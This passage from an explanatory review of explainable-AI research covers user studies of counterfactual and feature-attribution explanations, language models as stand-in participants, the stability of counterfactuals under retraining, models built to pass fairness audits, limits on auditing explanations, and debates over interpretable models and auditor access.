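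Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions themselves may have caused part of the fall in accuracy with LIME. People's comments suggest that LIME also contributed, since some scanned the highlighted words instead of reading the biography.

### Do people predict the model better, or only feel that they do?

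In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested counterfactuals on 127 people with a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses a standard formula based on weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether the stomach is full. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people, with feedback after each, then did the same for 40 new people without feedback.

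Three groups got different feedback. One group got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another got a cause, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third was told only that he was over the limit.

| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
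| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactuals predicted significantly better than those who saw only the outcome, but they were not significantly more satisfied or trusting. They were much more satisfied and trusting than people who saw causes, but did not predict significantly better. A developer who chose between counterfactuals and causes by asking users would therefore find a large difference, even though users learned about as much from either.

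People also improved with practice only when predicting from sex or a full stomach, which each have two values. They did not improve with units, weight or drinking time, whatever feedback they got. This result is discouraging for lenders, because counterfactuals about loans usually concern amounts such as income and debt. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) compared counterfactuals for single cases and for groups, and found only modest differences in accuracy, perhaps because participants did well from the start.

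Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four experiments with 720 people in total. In each experiment, half of the participants used the alcohol app and half used an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, with the same numbers under unfamiliar names. Everyone saw 16 cases explained with either counterfactuals or causes, then judged 16 new ones.

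In the first experiment, people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's answers equally well with either. Their predictions were correct in 66% of the alcohol cases and 56% of the chemical ones, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions agreed with the app slightly more often after counterfactuals, but counterfactuals did better in only 8 of the 16 cases and causal explanations in 6. Explanations of either kind worked better when they mentioned the bad outcome, such as being over the limit.

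The last two experiments reversed all the app's answers and explanations. People's answers then matched the alcohol app's only 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the chemical app. They had seen 16 wrong answers about alcohol, yet they still expected sensible ones. This suggests that much of the 66% in the first experiment came from what people already knew about drinking rather than what they had learned about the app. Every group saw explanations, so the experiments can't show whether either kind of explanation helped.

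### Counterfactuals for the person deciding on the loan

In these experiments, people learned about a model and then worked without it, whereas a loan officer would have the prediction and explanation available while deciding. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested decisions made with this help. Their 288 participants each approved or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no help from the model, and another saw its prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. Four more groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, an anchor rule or three counterfactuals from DiCE. The model was wrong on three of the eight applications.

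People's odds of making a correct decision were about 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals as when they worked alone, and about 1.4 times as high with SHAP. The p-values were 0.015 and 0.035, so neither gain met the threshold of p < 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. They nevertheless report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy, but the result is better treated as a reason to run another experiment.

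The estimates in their follow-up analysis imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision when the model was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Participants still found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP values. Warren's participants had liked counterfactuals, but they read one sentence describing one change, whereas these participants had to compare three altered applications.

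The model's confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation did. When confidence was high, the odds that people followed the prediction were about 3.4 times as great.

Results from other recent experiments are just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to improve this, including explanations, helped in 7 studies, made it worse in 5 and had no clear effect in 6. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the review provides little evidence about experienced loan officers or doctors.

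### Why do the results conflict?

One reason is that researchers choose how often the model is wrong. An explanation that makes people more likely to agree with a model helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong, so the overall result depends on how often the model is right. In Chen's biography task, the classifier was right 62.5% of the time, and people were right 71% of the time with examples and 64% with LIME. If the classifier had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 83% of the time with examples and 86% with LIME. Experiments often include extra errors so that there are enough to study, which favours explanations that make people sceptical.

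People need some prior knowledge to check an explanation against. Someone who can see that a bird lacks a lorikeet's colours can use the neighbours to reject the label, but someone who can't tell two dog breeds apart can't use them this way. People who know the subject very well, as with digits, hardly need the explanation. Examples may therefore help most with tasks of medium difficulty, although no single experiment here varied difficulty enough to establish this.

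These examples also provide different kinds of evidence. Nguyen's neighbours always came from the network's predicted class, so they could cast doubt on its prediction only by looking different from the image. Chen's examples could have true answers that contradicted the classifier. A lender could provide this second kind of evidence by showing a loan officer whether similar past applicants repaid.

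### Language models as stand-in participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to ask whether language models could take part instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies, including Warren's alcohol experiment and Chen's income task. The other three concerned improving a medical model, acting on advice after a loan refusal, and choosing films. They expected the models to put the explanations in the same order as people did, but not to match people's scores. They measured this agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

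The average correlation over all models and studies was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, at 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B did worst, at 0.31. Newer models were not clearly better, as GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.61. On the medical task, two Claude models had correlations of −0.5.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because three of the five studies compare only three conditions. A random order of three conditions has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order half of the time. The human orders are uncertain too. In Chen's income task, people scored 61.1% without the classifier and 60.6% with LIME. That difference could easily be due to chance, but Kenny and colleagues treat it as a fixed ranking that the models should reproduce.

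The models' background knowledge also differs from people's. The models were so good at guessing professions from biographies that explanations could hardly help, and the researchers left this task out of the main average. The researchers were also concerned that the models had learned the alcohol experiment's formula in training, so they invented a new rule with features called x1, x2 and so on. This prevents the models from relying on memory, but it also removes the everyday knowledge of drinking that shaped people's answers in Celar and Byrne's experiments. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to compare explanations before a study with people, not to replace it.

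## How far do these explanations describe the model's real behaviour?

If a query confirms that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 50, that statement about the lender's model is true. It is less clear whether she can conclude that it will still hold next year, or what an auditor can conclude from it about how the model treats other people.

### The same explanation from different rules

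Suppose the lender adds a clause to the toy rule that refuses everyone over 60. The applicant is 35, so under either version the lender would refuse her now and approve her with an income of 50. No counterfactual that keeps her age the same can show which version the lender is using.

Collecting more explanations helps an auditor only if they cover the relevant groups. If 5% of applicants are over 60, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen explanations will be for an applicant over 60.

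Even explanations for older applicants may not mention age, because many methods hold it fixed since nobody can get younger. Suppose the lender requires a score of 40 from people over 60, rather than refusing them outright, and a score of 20 from everyone else. A 65-year-old with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 would learn that she needed an income of 70. This is true and she can act on it, but it doesn't show that a younger applicant with the same debt needs only 50.

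The auditor could find the difference by changing only the age and checking whether the output changes. Wachter and colleagues contrast their approach with a similar test by Kusner and co-workers, who call a decision fair only if it would stay the same for a person of another race or sex. Changing age alone can miss indirect discrimination, for example if the model penalises people who have held a bank account for over 40 years.

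LIME and similar methods describe the model's behaviour across a whole neighbourhood of the input. Wachter and colleagues point out that such descriptions involve a trade-off between accuracy, simplicity and the size of the area where they hold. A counterfactual avoids this trade-off because it describes the model's behaviour only at the two inputs it compares.

### Equally good models and retrained ones

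Ignatiev and colleagues found that a single decision often has many equally close counterfactuals. The choice of model adds another source of variation. Suppose nearly all of the lender's past borrowers had a debt of about 10. These three rules would then make almost the same decisions about them, so the lender would have little reason to prefer one:

| Approve if | Income the applicant needs if her debt stays at 15 | Debt she needs if her income stays at 40 |
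|---|---|---|
| income − debt is at least 30 | 45 | 10 |
| income − 2 × debt is at least 20 | 50 | 10 |
| income − 3 × debt is at least 10 | 55 | 10 |

The advice about income depends on which rule the lender chose, but the advice about debt does not, because a debt of 10 makes her similar to past borrowers, and the rules agree about them. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci reported a similar pattern on real data in their 2020 paper *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. Counterfactuals that resembled the training data were more likely to remain valid under other equally accurate models than counterfactuals that changed the input as little as possible, but they required larger changes.

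Retraining causes the same problem over time. If the lender's threshold has risen from 20 to 22 by the time the applicant earns 50, the lender will refuse her again. Stefanowski warns that explanation methods designed for a fixed model become outdated and misleading when the data keep changing, and he has worked on adapting counterfactuals to such data.

One solution is to look for a change that would satisfy every model the lender might plausibly use next. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a method of this kind, called ROAR, in 2021. In simplified form, it solves:

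min over x′, max over g in M: loss(g(x′), approve) + λ × d(x, x′)

M is a set of slightly altered models, and the search looks for a change that works even under the one least favourable to the applicant. Suppose the threshold could rise to 22 and the weight on debt to 2.2. She would then need an income of 22 + 2.2 × 15 = 55, a raise of 15 instead of 10. If the model never changes, a third of that raise is unnecessary.

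ROAR assumes a limit on how far the model's weights can move. Hamman and co-workers objected in 2023 that a neural network's weights can change a great deal while its predictions hardly change. Their method samples points around a proposed counterfactual and favours it if the scores there are high and vary little. They proved that a counterfactual scoring well enough on this measure is likely to remain valid when the model changes but its predictions on realistic data stay much the same. The proof does not cover a lender that tightens its standards in a recession. The lender could protect applicants more simply by promising to honour its advice for a year.

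### What the advice takes for granted

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the assumptions behind such advice in their 2020 paper *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. To make the changes a counterfactual describes, people have to change their circumstances, and one action often affects several numbers on the form. Suppose the applicant takes a job in another city that pays 50 and borrows 3 to move there. Her score is now 50 − 2 × 18 = 14, so the lender refuses her even though she did what the explanation suggested.

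Barocas and his co-authors add that the lender's data do not show how a change would affect other parts of an applicant's life. A second job might raise her income but leave her no time to care for a parent.

They also point out that such advice assumes a stable model, a yes-or-no outcome, and features that always push the decision in the same direction. A neural network might approve incomes from 50 to 55 but refuse 58, so an applicant who aimed for 50 and reached 58 would be refused. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who makes only the changes needed for approval may get an expensive loan.

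A lender that knew more about the applicant's life could give her better advice, but it would have to collect more of her private information. It would still choose which counterfactual to show her, and its interests may differ from hers.

Wachter and colleagues left causal links out of their method partly because companies would find it extremely difficult to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public. Even so, a lender that presents a counterfactual as advice should warn the applicant that it applies only if her other features stay the same.

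### Models built to pass an audit

An auditor can use counterfactuals to check whether a lender's model treats two groups, such as men and women, alike. She finds the nearest approved application for each refused applicant and compares the average distance for each group. If women need larger changes than men, the model may be unfair.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that a model's owner can defeat this check. They trained neural networks for which standard search methods found changes of similar size for both groups. When the favoured group's data was altered slightly, the same methods found much smaller changes for that group. In one example, the alteration changed a man's age by half a year. An owner could therefore pass the check and still offer favoured applicants an easier route to approval.

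The table gives the average distance to the counterfactual for networks that predict violent crime in US communities from 99 features. The protected group consists of communities where most residents are black:

| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities after the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Wachter, favouring fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
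| Search guided by prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

On credit data with seven features, the alteration roughly halved the distance. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

The manipulation exploits local minima, which make the search stop at a distant counterfactual when a much closer one exists. The distant one may still flip the output, so an auditor who checks only for that would find nothing wrong.

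Slack and colleagues tested the manipulation only on neural networks and assumed that the owner knew which search method the auditor would use. The manipulation became much less effective when the search started from a noisy copy of each person's data. For Wachter's method, the alteration then reduced the distance by a factor of only 1.2 instead of 20.1, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Using fewer features or a smaller network also weakened the manipulation, but cutting the number of parameters to a quarter lowered accuracy from 80% to 72%.

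Slack and colleagues also call for searches that are guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual. The hardness results of Artelt and colleagues suggest that this will often be impractical for large networks. Still, an auditor can run several different searches and keep the closest result. She can use it to show that the lender's own explanation was much too far away, even if there is a closer one she hasn't found.

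### Checking explanations against past decisions

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculated how many decisions an auditor would need to see in order to check the explanations that came with them. The auditor cannot choose which inputs to test and has only past decisions and their explanations.

A local explanation here consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that is supposed to match the classifier there. For the toy applicant, the explanation might be "the lender refuses everyone with an income of 35 to 45 and a debt of 13 to 17". The rule's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom it is wrong. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations have a local loss above some limit γ, such as 10%.

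To do this, she needs other people who fall inside the regions. If a region contains 1% of all applicants, 1,000 past decisions will include about ten of them. If it contains one applicant in a million, they will almost certainly include none. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use λ for the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method for which, ignoring constants and logarithms, this number is enough:

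1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the tolerance on the limit γ, and ε₂ is the tolerance on the final estimate. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives about a million decisions.

The regions can be far smaller when there are many features. In an example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the data lie on three nested spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. If an explanation for a point on the outer sphere combines a ball-shaped region with a linear rule, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the region, or the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one point in 20,000 with 10 features and about one in 69 trillion with 30.

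They conclude that groups of users can never verify explanations in high-dimensional cases and that an auditor needs more access to the model. But their theorem covers only an auditor who cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who can submit applications could place them inside the region. If the toy explanation were wrong for 5% of the region, 59 test applications chosen at random from it would have a 95% chance of revealing an error, however few real applicants fall there. The auditor would still need a description of the region and a way to generate realistic inputs, and generating them is difficult for images.

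The theorem also does not cover SHAP, which provides no region or local rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that an explanation that passes the audit could still mislead people in other ways.

### What feature scores cannot show

People often use feature scores to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a higher income would lead to a more favourable decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot answer such questions reliably.

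Both methods are complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some reference data. They are also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. These sound like desirable properties, but a model with only one feature shows the problem. Suppose the applicant has an income of 40 and the reference data consist of two people with incomes of 20 and 60. Here are the outputs of two models:

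| Income | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Model B | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Both models output 10 at an income of 40, and the reference average is 5, so income gets a score of 5 in each. Yet a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt her under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to any two ways a model might behave near an input. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide which of the two is true. The theorem limits how well any such test can perform in the worst case:

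specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a test is guaranteed to detect a falling output 90% of the time, there are models with a rising output for which it gives a false alarm about 90% of the time. Tossing a coin weighted to report a falling output 90% of the time would achieve the same rates.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the reference data includes values outside the neighbourhood, which is almost always true. The second is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave differently near the input and further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models like the toy rule do not.

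The worst case might not be typical of trained networks, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

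Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow.

Direct queries avoid the problem. If the output can change by at most L per unit of distance, and a feature can change it by at least ε within a distance of δ, then n random queries detect the effect with a probability of at least:

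1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries have a 92% chance of detecting the effect and never raise a false alarm. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that an investigator needs about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detecting the effect.

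Rankings of features have a further problem when several models fit the data equally well. Suppose a lender records both salary and bank deposits, which are nearly identical for most people. One accurate model might rely on salary and another on deposits. Faithful rankings would then put salary first for one model and deposits first for the other, so they would not be stable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under these conditions, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof. Leaving the two features tied avoids the contradiction, but the ranking is then no longer complete.

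Agreement between attribution methods doesn't establish that their scores describe the model's real behaviour. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual requirements for these methods, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar scores. Two methods that meet them may therefore agree because of their shared design.

### Causes nobody suspected

The newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting". LIME revealed this because the words were in the text and looked out of place. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when a person does not know what to look for and the misleading cue is absent from the inputs she sees.

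The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some of the training sets, they added a cue to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into that class. For a normal network, the figure had to be below 10%. They then compared the two kinds of network using heatmaps, influence functions and a method that measures reliance on named concepts.

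When the researchers knew the cue and examined images that contained it, the explanations could usually reveal the tag or the stripes, but the blur was much harder to detect. When the images did not contain the cue, no method reliably revealed the fault. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag for networks that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. These are the median answers:

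| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned about possible cues and saw the named concepts rejected the faulty network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. The table does show that people who had not been warned rated the faulty network one point lower with any of the explanations than without. But their rating of 3 indicates only hesitation, and those who saw influential images were just as hesitant about the normal network.

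Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations often contain the necessary information even if people cannot see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without, then trained a second classifier to identify the kind of network from an explanation. On images of simple shapes, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential examples, compared with 50% for guessing. It often worked even on images without the cue.

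This partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The second classifier learned from many networks already known to have that fault, whereas a developer who has one new network and doesn't suspect a fault has no such examples.

Counterfactuals could easily have the same blind spot, though neither study tested them. An image generator that has never seen a hospital tag cannot add one, and a search for the smallest change that flips the prediction may find one that does not involve the tag. If a hospital has labelled X-rays in which the tag and the diagnosis do not match, slice discovery may reveal from the classifier's errors on those images that it relies on the tag, even if nobody suspected this.

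### Simpler models, more access or more queries?

Because of such problems, Cynthia Rudin recommends that people stop using models that need these explanations. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be the model itself. It also argues that for tables of meaningful features, simple models are often as accurate as complex ones. The existence of many models that fit the data equally well makes counterfactuals unstable, but it also supports her argument, because at least one of those models is likely to be simple.

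Her first argument works better against simplified copies of a model than against counterfactuals, which describe two inputs exactly. But publishing the toy rule would let anyone see the clause about people over 60, and would let applicants work out their own options instead of relying on the lender's choice.

A readable model can still be unfair. Wachter et al. cite a study by Grgic-Hlaca et al. in which restricting a model mainly to features people considered fair slightly increased its racial bias and made it less accurate. Rudin's proposal also doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a complex model already in use. Simple models are also harder to build for photographs than for loan applications.

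Stephen Casper and co-workers argued in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to examine a model's weights, activations and gradients and to fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see documentation, code and information about the training data. Gradients make searches for failures more effective, and documentation can reveal a hospital tag that no one would think to test. Companies could protect their secrets by letting auditors work in secure facilities.

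The evidence partly supports this position. An auditor with the weights could search for closer counterfactuals far more efficiently, and for small networks she could prove that none exists. But access to internals doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Bilodeau's theorem still applies to Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients, and the methods in Adebayo's study failed to detect unknown cues even though they used gradients, hidden layers or training data. Letting auditors submit test applications would remove much of the problem that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg identified, without revealing any weights.

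The defence of output-only explanations rests on a narrower claim, that they correctly state how changing the input changes the classification. Freiesleben describes counterfactual explanations this way, as true conditional statements, and Wachter and colleagues likewise argue that such statements can be correct without any knowledge of the model's internal logic or of cause and effect in the world. For example, "You would have got the loan with an income of 50" is just as true if the lender's program looks up its answers in a table.

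This defence works for a counterfactual that someone has tested on the actual model. The counterfactual is true however the model works internally, though it may no longer hold if the lender changes the model. A claim that no smaller change would have worked, or that age played no part in the lender's decisions, needs further evidence. An auditor could gather some evidence about age by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age, including pairs with ages on either side of 60.
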